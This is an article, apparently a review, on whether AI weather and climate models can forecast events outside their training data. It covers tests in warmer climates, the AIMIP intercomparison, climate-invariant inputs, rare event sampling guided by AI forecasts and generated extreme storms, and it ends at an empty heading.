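If the whole ocean warmed by 4 °C, water at 15 °C would reach 19 °C, which is already ordinary closer to the equator. Water at 30 °C would reach 34 °C, which almost no open ocean reaches today. The training data contain precedents for the 19 °C water, but a model has to extrapolate for the 34 °C water. Even the precedents are imperfect, because they come from closer to the equator, where day length and the Coriolis effect are different.

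Beucler, Neelin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to snow in their October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. They consider it plausible that today's range of latitudes and altitudes already covers the conditions that snow will meet in a warmer world. A warming slope, for example, may come to resemble a lower slope today. CliMA, a climate model that combines physical equations with learned parts, therefore uses a learned snow model constrained to conserve water and energy.

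Carbon dioxide, by contrast, mixes almost evenly through the atmosphere, so no region can show what twice the present level would do. Its level has varied somewhat over the historical record, but ocean temperatures rose along with it, and a network cannot easily separate their effects. The review therefore requires, at a minimum, that AI climate models take greenhouse gases and other causes of climate change as inputs that researchers can vary independently, and that researchers test the models outside the range of their training data.

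The difficulty also depends on the length of the simulation. A ten-day forecast starts from a state that already contains the extra warmth, and the model only has to carry it forward. In a simulation lasting decades, the starting state stops mattering, so the model has to produce the warmer atmosphere from ocean temperatures and any other inputs.

### Ten-day forecasts from other climates

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather without retraining them. They ran a ten-day forecast from every day of three years. The year 1955 represented the pre-industrial climate and was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, which represented the present. The third year, 2049, came from a detailed physics-based simulation and was about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023, or 2.9 °C above pre-industrial levels.

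All three models made skilful forecasts in all three climates, and their typical temperature errors in 2049 were comparable to those in 2023. But the global average temperature drifted as the forecasts went on.

| Average drift (°C per day) | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.03 | about 0 | −0.04 |
| GraphCast | +0.03 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

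AIFS forecasts drifted towards the model's training data, warming in the cold climate and cooling in the warm one. Over ten days in 2049, its forecasts cooled by 0.4 °C, more than a quarter of the temperature difference between 2023 and 2049. Pangu-Weather cools in every climate, so only about 0.04 °C of its daily drift in 2049 is specific to the warmer climate. GraphCast's global average temperature held steady only because it cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans by similar amounts.

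Over land, the drift had a similar spatial pattern to the temperature difference between 2049 and 2023. The models also cooled the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where sea ice had disappeared in the simulation. Their inputs do not include sea ice, so they could not take its loss into account. Rackow and colleagues expect that adding sea ice, ocean and land variables would reduce some of these errors.

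They conclude that the processes that shape weather over a few days may not differ fundamentally in a warmer climate. This is the most hopeful reading of the results, and it is consistent with translocation. Temperatures vary by tens of degrees between regions and seasons, so a warming of 1.5 °C leaves most local values within the range of the training data. Good average scores are weak evidence of extrapolation, both for this reason and because ordinary days dominate them.

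The reference data may also have helped. The 2049 simulation used a version of the European centre's forecast model, and the developers of AIFS and GraphCast had fine-tuned them on data from that model. Rackow and colleagues suggest that this explains why AIFS had smaller errors in the first two days of its 2049 forecasts than in the first two days of its 2023 forecasts.

### The Oroville storm in a warmer world

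In February 2017, an atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of very moist air) contributed to damage at the Oroville Dam in California, which led to the evacuation of more than 150,000 people. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) examines how the same storm would have developed in a colder and a warmer climate. It compares four AI models with MPAS-A, a physics-based model with a resolution of three kilometres over California.

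They changed the temperatures in the starting state by amounts taken from 20 climate models. One version removed the warming since the late nineteenth century, which they treat as a moderate test of extrapolation. The other added the warming projected for 2080 to 2099 under very high emissions, which they treat as a strong test. They then tracked how these forecasts differed from one that began with the unaltered state.

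MPAS-A kept the added warmth over most of the area throughout the storm, while Pangu-Weather and GraphCast lost part of it. Within 24 hours, the original FourCastNet and especially its successor SFNO lost almost all of the added warmth at a height of about 1.5 kilometres.

The results for moisture were better. In MPAS-A, the warming that has already happened added about 1 kilogram of water vapour per square metre over the dam, or 5% to 6%. FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast gave similar increases, while SFNO gave very little. In the strong test, MPAS-A added 4 and 6 kilograms at the storm's two peaks, and the AI models added less. For past warming, however, a 540-member ensemble based on FourCastNet gave a larger increase at the first peak than the MPAS-A ensemble did, 1.08 kilograms against 0.56.

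SFNO's loss of the signal looks like a plain failure to extrapolate, but the starting state was partly to blame. Warm air takes up more room, so a layer between two pressure levels becomes thicker when it warms:

change in thickness = (R/g) × ln(p₁/p₂) × change in temperature

R is the gas constant for air (287 joules per kilogram per degree), g is the acceleration due to gravity, and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top of the layer. If the air between 1,000 and 500 hPa warms by 4 °C, the layer should become about 81 metres thicker. A starting state with the new temperatures and the old heights is inconsistent, because the heights are still those of the colder atmosphere.

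MPAS-A corrects such contradictions before it starts. When Baño-Medina and colleagues made a similar correction for the AI models, SFNO recovered much of the warming and reproduced its spatial pattern well. SFNO had apparently relied on the heights and treated the new temperatures as an error. FourCastNet also improved, but Pangu-Weather and GraphCast moved further from MPAS-A. The correction used approximations, including a neural network for some variables, so it could have introduced its own errors.

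The experiment therefore measures two abilities at once, handling a warmer state and handling an inconsistent one. It also covers only one storm and treats a physics-based model's output as the truth.

### Eight models and a warmer ocean

The main test over decades is the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), which Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIMIP Phase 1*. Six groups submitted eight AI models. With some exceptions, the groups trained the models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then used them to simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024. The organisers supplied the observed ocean temperatures and sea ice. They left out carbon dioxide because it rises steadily, so a network can use its level to tell the date and learn when particular events, such as major El Niños, happened.

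Most of the models reproduced the average climate of the period more closely than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model used for comparison, partly because they were both trained on ERA5 and tested against it. The groups then repeated the simulations with the entire ocean 2 °C and 4 °C warmer. No observations exist for such a world, but physics-based models agree that the air over the ocean should warm by about as much as the water, and the land by more.

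| Model | Response to the warmer ocean |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Fairly close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | General warming without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the ocean and cooling over land |

NeuralGCM-HRD is a hybrid whose large-scale winds come from physical equations, with a network for the smaller processes. Its success therefore says little about learning from data alone. (The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is the same system at a coarser resolution.)

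DLESyM has no such equations, but its inputs may have helped it warm the land. A network on a global grid needs a number in every cell, including land cells, which have no ocean temperature. DLESyM's developers filled these cells by interpolating between coasts and warmed the filled values along with the ocean, so the model received warmer values over land too. The developers of ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 used values that stayed the same in the warm runs. That could make the land too cool, but it cannot fully explain the results, because ArchesWeather still warmed the land and ACE2.1, which did not use such filling, cooled it. Henn and colleagues conclude that the design of the networks must also matter.

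*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the AI models disagree about monthly temperatures over land. The variance between models was 0.73 °C² in the training period and 1.42 °C² with the ocean 2 °C warmer, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. These figures probably understate the disagreement, since they leave out cBottle and MD-1.5, two of the three models that simulated cooling over land.

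In the present climate, the AI models' predictions varied less from one another than those of a comparable group of physics-based models, whose variance was 2.18 °C². This agreement is little reason for confidence, because the AI models had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. The AI models also produced milder extremes. Their threshold for the hottest 1% of monthly land temperatures was more than 1 °C lower than that of the physics-based group. But the physics-based models had larger average errors and varied too much compared with ERA5, so their errors may explain part of the gap.

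### The right trend for the wrong reason

A model could fail with a uniformly warmer ocean and still be useful for the more gradual warming of the real world. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues therefore looked at the warming that has already occurred in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026). In ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. The middle 90% of physics-based simulations warmed by between 0.63 and 1.06 °C, while the middle 90% of AIMIP simulations ranged from a cooling of 0.28 °C to a warming of 1.18 °C. These years were almost entirely within the AI models' training data, so extrapolation does not explain the failures. A network can score well on steps of a few hours or days without learning a trend that adds only a few hundredths of a degree a year.

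Some models reproduced the trend well, but a further test on ACE2-ERA5, an earlier version of ACE, showed why that may not be enough. ACE2-ERA5 receives carbon dioxide as an input and matched the observed land warming. When Baxter and colleagues held carbon dioxide fixed and let the ocean warm as observed, the land warming disappeared. Physics-based models kept about two-thirds of their land warming in a similar experiment (0.60 out of 0.90 °C), because a warmer ocean itself warms the land. ACE2-ERA5 had tied land warming to its carbon dioxide input, although carbon dioxide warms the land mostly through the ocean.

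The opposite error also occurs. Most AIMIP models correctly simulated cooling in the lower stratosphere, although they received no information about carbon dioxide or ozone, the main causes. They had probably learned that the stratosphere is cooler in years when the ocean is warmer. This shortcut works as long as the two change together. It would fail if people cooled the Earth's surface by reflecting sunlight while carbon dioxide stayed high.

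The clearest case of memorisation is the quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator that arises within the atmosphere and does not follow from ocean temperatures. cBottle-1.3 matched its timing with a correlation of 0.98 during the training period, but only −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. Baxter and colleagues conclude that reproducing the training record is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model outside it.

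### Training on combinations that never occurred

In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) argues that networks give "very diverse and mostly unreliable responses" to a warmer ocean because of the correlations they learn. For example, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network learns to rely on persistence. If the ocean suddenly warms, the network may leave the air unchanged. He reports early results suggesting that training on irregular, almost random changes in ocean temperature might help networks separate causes from correlations, even though such changes are unrealistic.

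Experiments with the ACE family support this idea. One version, ACE2-SOM, was trained on a physics-based model's simulations of climates with present, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. According to the review by Beucler and colleagues, it reproduced a climate with tripled carbon dioxide, including extreme rain. Tripled carbon dioxide lies between the doubled and quadrupled levels in the training data, so this is interpolation.

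The same model failed when researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide. The simulated atmosphere should have warmed gradually along with the ocean, but it reached its final temperature within about 90 days and violated conservation of energy. The training data included quadrupled carbon dioxide and a cool ocean, but never together, much like the high wind and high humidity in region A.

The developers trained a newer version, ACE2S-SHiELD+, with additional simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random while ocean temperatures rose. It was better at separating the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature, including in combinations kept out of its training, and needed about 25% fewer samples than either of its predecessors. The added simulations provide examples that the real world lacks, but they come from a physics-based model, so the emulator's projections can only be as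 accurate as that model's.

### Inputs that stay within range

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) had earlier tried to make what their networks learned in one climate apply in another by replacing three inputs whose range shifts as the climate warms. The networks were meant to replace part of a climate model. They use the temperature, humidity and other conditions in a column of air to predict how clouds, turbulence and radiation heat and moisten it.

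They started with specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Its upper limit, the saturation value, rises steeply with temperature, so a warmer climate brings values that a colder one never has. They divided specific humidity by the saturation value to get relative humidity, which stays mostly between 0 and 100% in any climate.

Next they replaced temperature with the buoyancy of an imagined parcel of air rising from near the surface, which indicates whether storm clouds can grow. Finally, they divided the heat that evaporation carries upwards by the dryness of the air near the surface. The result depends mainly on wind, which changes much less with warming.

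A simplified example shows what the first step achieves. Near sea level, air can hold about 15 grams of vapour per kilogram at 20 °C and about 24 grams at 28 °C. Suppose clouds form only above 80% relative humidity, and each further percentage point adds 5 units of heating. Suppose also that all the training data come from air at 20 °C, where 80% corresponds to 12 grams. A network that receives specific humidity can fit these data by starting the heating at 12 grams and adding 33.3 units for each further gram.

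| Temperature | Specific humidity (g/kg) | Relative humidity | True heating | Rule in grams | Rule in relative humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 13.5 | 90% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 28 °C | 18.0 | 75% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 28 °C | 21.6 | 90% | 50 | 320 | 50 |

When humidity is measured in grams of water vapour, both warm cases lie outside the range of the training data, and continuing the trend gives heating that is far too strong. Using relative humidity instead brings both cases within that range, so the network can apply what it learned from cooler air. This replaces extrapolation with a form of transfer, between climates instead of places.

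The transfer works only if the rule is the same in both climates. Suppose the heating also grows in proportion to the amount of vapour the air can hold. The true value in the last row is then 50 × 24/15 = 80, but the rule based on relative humidity gives 50. Choosing the right input requires knowledge of the physics, which the training data from one climate cannot provide.

Beucler and colleagues tested their method on a simulated ocean-covered planet. They trained networks in a climate 4 °C below the reference and tested them in one 4 °C above it. The table gives the mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴.

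| Model trained in the cold climate | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |

With the original inputs, the network beat linear regression in the climate it was trained on but did nearly three times as badly in the warmer one. In the tropics, where the extrapolation was greatest, replacing specific humidity alone cut the network's error by a factor of 5 to 10. With all three changes, its error in the warm climate came close to that of a network trained there (362).

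The method was less effective over land, where evaporation also depends on soil and plants. The tests were "offline", meaning that the networks' output did not feed back into a running climate model, where small errors could accumulate. The networks also received no carbon dioxide input, so the results cover the response to warming but not to the gas itself.

### Correcting future rain with past rain

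Another approach takes the warming from a climate model and uses historical data to correct that model's errors. For *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) trained a diffusion model on past and future simulations from MPI-LR, a coarse climate model that produces too little extreme rain. Their emulator takes the global average temperature and the day of the year and generates a worldwide map of that day's rain, temperature, humidity and wind.

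Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2090, so the researchers used a more detailed climate model, CESM-HR, as a stand-in for the real world. They fine-tuned the emulator on CESM-HR's simulation of 1950 to 2015 and tested it on 2080 to 2100, when the simulated world was more than 3 °C warmer. They limited fine-tuning to 2,500 steps, compared with about 100,000 in the original training, so that the emulator would retain what it had learned about warming.

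The correction carried over to the warmer climate. In MPI-LR, the heaviest daily rain of the year in the tropics increases by 3% per degree of global warming. The fine-tuned emulator gives 7.7%, much closer to the 6.6% in CESM-HR. For 3 °C of warming, the emulator's increase is about 23%, compared with 9% in MPI-LR and the correct value of 20% in CESM-HR.

This is the most encouraging result so far for extreme rain in a warmer climate, but the emulator did not extrapolate from the past alone. It had already been trained on MPI-LR simulations of a much warmer world, and it applied what it learned there to a second model's climate. Its map of where extreme rain increases most still came largely from MPI-LR, and fine-tuning did little to correct it. If MPI-LR is wrong about a region, the historical data may not reveal the error, because natural variations in local rainfall hide the effect of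 warming.

Bouabid and colleagues then fine-tuned the emulator on ERA5 instead and obtained an increase of 11.1% per degree in the tropics. Over land worldwide, rain that used to occur once in 50 years became about four times as frequent at 3 °C of warming, an increase at or above the upper end of current projections. In Western Africa it became 34 times as frequent at 4 °C. However, the emulator sometimes generates implausibly large amounts of rain, and conventional climate models give very different results for that region. The researchers say the results do not yet justify trusting the projections, and they want tests against several other detailed climate models first.

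## Can models be trained for events that no one has recorded?

Simulations can produce storms and heatwaves more extreme than any on record, and developers could train AI models on them. If a model cannot extrapolate from weak storms but can learn from strong ones in other places, as the evidence for translocation suggests, it might also learn from simulated ones. Researchers can now generate such events efficiently, but they have hardly tested whether training on them improves forecasts of real ones. There is more evidence for changing how errors are scored during training, but this mainly helps with extremes already in the training data.

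*Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of rare events such as disasters and financial crashes, presents artificial examples as a promising remedy for scarce data. For heatwaves, *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) proposed training a network on very long climate simulations and then on a reconstruction of real weather. It also warned that the simulations might contain too few relevant events.

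An ordinary simulation produces a once-in-1,000-years heatwave about once in 1,000 simulated years. Accurate statistics on such heatwaves require at least 10,000 simulated years, according to *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025). Detailed climate models need too much computing power to run for that long.

### Copying the promising runs

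Rare event sampling reduces the computing time needed by using most of it on runs that are heading towards the event. A program starts many runs of a physics-based model from slightly different states. At set times it pauses them and scores each on how likely it is to produce the event. It then replaces many of the low-scoring runs with copies of high-scoring ones, adding a tiny disturbance to each copy so that it develops differently.

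This selection makes the event far too common among the surviving runs, so each run has a weight that corrects for it. When the program turns one run into four, each copy gets a quarter of the original weight, and when it keeps only one run in four, each run it keeps gets four times its original weight.

Suppose 100 runs simulate a summer, and by mid-July, 20 of them have developed a high-pressure pattern that leads to an extreme heatwave 5% of the time. The other 80 never lead to one, so the true probability of an extreme heatwave is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. The program makes four copies of each run with the pattern and keeps a random quarter of the rest.

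| | Runs before | Runs after | Weight of each | Heatwaves expected | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure pattern | 20 | 80 | ¼ | 4 | 1 |
| Other patterns | 80 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The number of runs is still 100, but they produce four heatwaves on average instead of one. These heatwaves have a total weight of 1 out of 100, which gives the correct probability of 1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 4%. Repeating the selection several times makes it possible to simulate much rarer events.

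A poor score can make the method's estimates misleading. Suppose the heatwaves come from the other 80 runs instead, each with a 1.25% chance of producing one. The true probability is still 1%, but the program has stopped most of the runs that could produce a heatwave. About 78% of such experiments will find no heatwave at all, and most of the rest will find one and report a probability of 4%. The average over many experiments is correct, but almost any single estimate is misleading. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025), which applies the technique to extreme heat and daily rain in a climate model, describes an earlier version of its algorithm that was unbiased but likely to underestimate the extremes in any given run of the algorithm.

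### Using AI forecasts to choose the runs

Earlier climate studies usually scored a run by the current value of the quantity being studied, such as the temperature over France. This works for a whole season, because a hot summer tends to stay hot. It fails for a heatwave that lasts a week, because today's temperature is a poor predictor of the temperature ten days from now.

Lancelin and colleagues instead scored each run with an AI weather forecast. Their method, AI+RES, appeared in Physical Review Letters in August 2026. They used PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model with grid cells about 2.8 degrees wide, a fixed carbon dioxide level, and ocean temperatures that repeat the same yearly cycle. They adapted Pangu-Weather's design to build an emulator and trained it on 100 years of PlaSim's output.

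Each experiment targeted an extremely hot week starting on 1 August, in either France or the US Midwest. It followed 400 PlaSim runs from 2 July, and the program selected among them ten days before 1 August, five days before, and on the day itself. At each selection, the emulator made 100 slightly different forecasts from every run, and the run's score was the average forecast temperature for the target week. At the first selection, the expected number of copies was about five times as high for a run scoring one standard deviation above the mean as for a run scoring at the mean.

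PlaSim needs so little computing power that the researchers could also run it 50,000 times without any selection, which gave them a reference for very rare heatwaves.

| Method | PlaSim runs | Estimates of how often heatwaves occur |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 400 | Accurate up to about once in 50 years |
| Selection by current temperature | 400 | Level off beyond about once in 100 years |
| Selection by AI forecast | 400 | Accurate up to about once in 50,000 years |
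| AI emulator alone | None | Wrong even for events expected every few decades |

For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, the AI-guided method found more than 100 times as many examples as the same number of ordinary runs. It also made the estimated probabilities more precise, by a similar factor in the Midwest. In France, the gain in precision peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest heatwaves. The researchers suspect that the emulator's forecasts are worse for France because it isn't given soil moisture, which PlaSim simulates.

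These factors count only the PlaSim runs and leave out the computing time of the AI forecasts. In this test, the emulator ran only about ten times faster than PlaSim. At each selection it made 40,000 forecasts of one to two and a half weeks, which by a rough count took more computing time than the 400 runs they guided. Leaving out the forecasts is more reasonable with a detailed physics-based model, because an AI model can run 10,000 or more times faster.

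The stated frequencies also depend on the starting state. All runs in an experiment began from the same conditions on 2 July, so "once in 10,000 years" means once in 10,000 repeats of that particular summer. For France, the researchers chose the start that had led to the hottest target week in the emulator's training data. Estimating frequencies for summers in general would require either starting the runs earlier, in spring, or applying a further correction.

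AI+RES can work even if the emulator is wrong about events outside its training data, because the emulator only ranks the runs. PlaSim produces the heatwaves, and the weights correct for the selection. Suppose three runs are heading for 38, 41 and 44 °C, and the emulator forecasts 36, 37 and 38 °C. These forecasts are far too low, but the program measures each score relative to the average and spread of all the scores, so it would select the same runs as with perfect forecasts. If the emulator could not forecast above 38 °C and gave that value for all three runs, it could not distinguish them, and the method would lose efficiency. This emulator had no such limit, since it produced heatwaves well beyond the hottest in its training data when run alone.

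### Turning Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy

Hakim and Agrawal's "Gray Swan Factory" starts from a chosen disaster and works back to a starting state that produces it. The method needs a differentiable model, which lets a program calculate how each number in the starting state affects the forecast. They used the hybrid model NeuralGCM.

They defined a quantity J that is small when the forecast contains the storm they want:

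J = (z − g)² + a·D + b·N

Here z is the forecast height of the 1,000 hPa surface near where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012, and g is a target of −1,000 metres, which would mean an extraordinarily deep low. D is the average squared change to the starting temperatures, and penalising it keeps the altered state close to ERA5. N measures how much the height field changes in the first hour, and penalising it discourages artificial noise. The constants a and b set the strength of the two penalties.

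The program runs the forecast, calculates J and works backwards to find its derivative with respect to each number x in the starting state. In simplified form, it then changes the number by

x ← x − η ∂J/∂x

where η is a small step size. The backward calculation is the one that produced GraphCast's receptive field for Dubai, but here it extends over a forecast of two days or more. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses the same loop with GraphCast to refine starting conditions taken from ERA5.

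Hakim and Agrawal repeated the loop 1,000 times on a 48-hour forecast of Hurricane Fiona. Over the first 100 to 200 rounds, the storm's position at the end of the forecast shifted from Nova Scotia to the US coast. The storm then mainly deepened, reaching 919 hPa by the last round, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy.

Most of the effect came from changes to a trough in the jet stream, which then merged with the hurricane. Changing only the conditions outside the hurricane produced a storm of 954 hPa, whereas changing only the hurricane left the forecast largely unchanged. The method also turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into storms near the same spot, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

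The result does not show how likely such a storm is. In 1,000 forecasts with random changes of a similar size, no storm came near the altered Fiona in position or strength. The intensity also depends on the penalty a, which the researchers describe as arbitrary. Making it five times larger gives a storm of 940 hPa, and removing it gives 896 hPa. Rare event sampling takes longer to find a particular disaster, but its weights give a probability, which this method does not provide.

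### Can the model's storm be trusted?

AI+RES uses a physics-based model to confirm every event that the AI forecast picks out, but the altered Fiona has no such independent confirmation. The physics in its model is partly learned, and the search looks for starting states that make the model produce extreme output. The model could be wrong in some of those states, much as image classifiers are wrong on inputs designed to fool them.

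Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting state through two finer-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, whose networks were trained separately, and got similar storms of 927 and 929 hPa. This makes it less likely that the storm is a quirk of one network, but all three versions share a basic design and were trained on ERA5. The researchers also compared the trough with balloon measurements. It reached −22 °C at the 500 hPa level, while the record low for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, is −21 °C. They judge the trough to be near the limit of what has been observed at that time of year.

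The predicted pressures are unreliable. For most of the unaltered forecast, the coarse model gave Fiona a central pressure of 985 to 990 hPa, about 50 hPa above the real storm's 930 to 935, so it cannot establish how low the pressure would fall in an imaginary hurricane. Hakim and Agrawal want tests in a detailed physics-based model that can represent the storm's core.

Fully learned generators have even less outside support. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) uses one to produce a thousand 66-hour weather sequences that all end in the same disaster, such as Hurricane Sandy or the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. It acknowledges that some of the sequences may not be physically realistic. StormGen, which generated rainstorms beyond its training data, has the same weakness. In *WIND* (2026), a learned model started from an artificially warm and moist state but drifted back towards its training climate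 and greatly underestimated the extreme event. To prevent this, the researchers had to impose the extra warmth and moisture on the global average at every step.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also applies rare event sampling inside an emulator, and checks the estimates against about ten million ordinary samples from the same emulator. Agreement shows that the sampling found the emulator's own rare events efficiently, but does not show whether the atmosphere would produce them equally often.

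Wessel and colleagues suggest using rare event simulations for testing instead, to check whether AI models can forecast extremes that are missing from the real record. A physics-based simulation would supply both the starting state and the correct outcome.

### Giving rare cases more weight

A simpler approach keeps the same data but changes how much each example counts in training. If 10 examples out of 1,000 are extreme and each counts three times, their share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 3%. This addresses data imbalance, because errors on the rare cases count more in training. It does nothing for a true gray swan, because the training data contain no examples of it to reweight.

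The extra weight also changes which forecast is best. Suppose that certain conditions bring 60 millimetres of rain on one day in ten and no rain on the other nine. The starting state gives no clue which day it will be. With ordinary squared error, the best forecast is the average, 6 millimetres. If the wet day has weight w, the best forecast becomes

60 × 0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9)

A weight of 3 raises the forecast to 15 millimetres, and a weight of 800 raises it to 59, so that the network would forecast a deluge on all ten days. Weighting can therefore hide the effect of blurring by raising the peaks, but it gives the network no information about when or where the rain will fall.

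*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes HRRRCast, an AI model that imitates a detailed American physics-based weather model. More than 90% of its training samples have little rain or weak radar echoes. Carpenter and colleagues saw both a benefit and a danger in giving extreme values more weight during training. They raised the weight only for hourly rain and radar echoes, smoothly from 1 for ordinary values to 3 for the most extreme.

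In their tuning experiments, this improved forecasts of heavy rain and strong echoes. A maximum weight of 5 brought little further benefit for rain, and they found that weights that are too high can make the distribution of forecast values less realistic. Some short-range forecasting systems use weights of up to 800.

*ExtremeCast* (2024) instead uses an asymmetric loss to counter models' tendency to underestimate extremes. *TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, 2026) tested five AI models and the European centre's HRES against a worldwide catalogue of extreme events. In forecasts one day ahead, the models tended to predict too little extreme heat and cold but too much extreme wind. A loss that strengthened all predicted extremes would therefore make the wind errors worse.

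Giving extreme outcomes more weight in training rewards exaggerated forecasts, as does scoring forecasts only on extreme days. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) warns of this and instead trains models with threshold-weighted proper scores, the kind that Van Velthoven and colleagues used for evaluation.

### Training on probabilities

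Probabilistic scores address blurring more directly, because they remove the reward for forecasting an average. One common score for an ensemble is

average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are randomly chosen members of the ensemble. Lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread.

In the earlier example of a storm that will drop 60 millimetres on one of two neighbouring boxes, squared error favoured a forecast of 30 in both. An ensemble in which every member forecasts 30 in both boxes scores 30 − 0 = 30 for each box. If half of the members put 60 in one box and half put it in the other, the score for each box is 30 − 15 = 15. Training on this score therefore teaches a network to produce sharp storms in different places instead of one blurred storm.

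Messori and colleagues find that generative and ensemble models keep more fine detail, which often reverses their ranking against physics-based models for rain and wind. Decancq and colleagues report that recent changes to how developers build and train single-forecast models have also reduced smoothing while keeping average errors low.

Sharper forecasts do not solve the shortage of examples, however. Carpenter and colleagues trained a separate version of HRRRCast on a probabilistic score, and its probabilities were more reliable for most variables, but rain and radar echoes remained difficult. If the training data for the dry region A stop at an inflow of 10, a network can produce a sharp ensemble around a rainfall of 25 when the true value is 55.

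### Does training on generated extremes help?

There is little evidence that retraining on generated extremes improves forecasts of real unprecedented events. In their November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates among the approaches that "remain largely untested". Hakim and Agrawal propose adding controlled numbers of generated storms to a model's training data, but leave this to future work. The University of Chicago likewise describes better training data as a possible benefit of AI+RES.

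The best partial evidence concerns tropical cyclone intensity. *3DTCR* (2026) trains a generative network on detailed simulations from WRF, a physics-based model, to add structure to storms in global AI forecasts, and it reports better intensity predictions. But ERA5 supplied the starting and boundary conditions for the WRF simulations, so they are finer versions of past weather. The simulations make the training data less coarse, but they do not show that a network can learn from storms that never happened.

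Two other encouraging results come from tests that used simulations for both training and evaluation and included no real extreme events. The ACE emulator improved after training on artificial combinations of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature. The rainfall emulator of Bouabid and colleagues, trained on warming simulated by one climate model, worked fairly well in the warmer climate simulated by another.

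It is also difficult to decide how strongly to retrain a model. Too much training on new data can erase what a network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To avoid this, Bouabid and colleagues kept their fine-tuning short and lowered the learning rate tenfold. Too little training may leave the model's earlier behavior in place, as Chalumeau and colleagues found with the weak cyclones of FGN and GenCast. A developer who adds simulated storms to a model trained on ERA5 could run into either problem.

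### Errors inherited from the simulator

A generated event can be no more reliable than the simulator that produced it. In region A, each unit of inflow above 10 adds 3 units of rain. If a simulator adds only 2, it gives 10 + 2 × 15 = 40 units at an inflow of 25, instead of the true 55. A network trained on the simulation will learn to predict 40. Rare event sampling can supply thousands more days with an inflow of 25, but all of them will have the same error. The weights correct only for how the runs were selected, not for errors in the simulated physics. Lancelin and colleagues state that they did not examine how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves represent real ones.

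Real data can correct some of these errors. Region B's records run up to an inflow of 30 and would show that the simulated rain is too weak, so a network that shares what it learns between regions could apply the correction to region A. But neither region has records at an inflow of 40, so the forecast there depends on whether the simulator's physics still holds.

The correction may also miss some features. In the emulator built by Bouabid and colleagues, it missed the regional pattern of increasing rain. They therefore recommend choosing the original climate model carefully and repeating the training with several others to see how much the regional projections vary.

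## When should a forecast of an unprecedented event be trusted?

A forecast of an unprecedented event deserves the most trust when equally strong events of the same kind have happened elsewhere and a physics-based model gives a similar forecast. It deserves the least when the process causing the event is missing from the training data. Forecasts of mild conditions need checking too, because an AI model can miss a disaster outside the range of its training data without indicating high uncertainty. Forecasting centres guard against this by running AI and physics-based models side by side.

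### Failure without warning

Agreement within an ensemble, which forecasters usually take as a sign of certainty, can also come from a gap in training that all the models share. When FourCastNet was trained without strong cyclones, every one of its forecasts for Hurricane Lee was far too weak, and they agreed because the models behind them all had that gap. In their SIAM News article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that the model relied on what it had learned "to confidently predict mild conditions" as a catastrophe approached.

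A realistic weather map does not prove that a model is within the range of its training data either. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) reports that a later version of FourCastNet turned random starting conditions into coherent weather. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, call this kind of failure "silent extrapolation". They attribute it to the smoothness of the functions that networks learn, which makes the output for an unfamiliar input resemble the outputs for nearby familiar inputs.

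A model can fail badly on a rare event with little effect on its average score. If its error is ten times the usual size on one day in 20 years, its average error over those 7,300 days rises by only 0.12%. A new model with this flaw that is 5% better than the old one on ordinary days would still have a clearly lower average error, even if the day it failed mattered most.

### The cost of a miss

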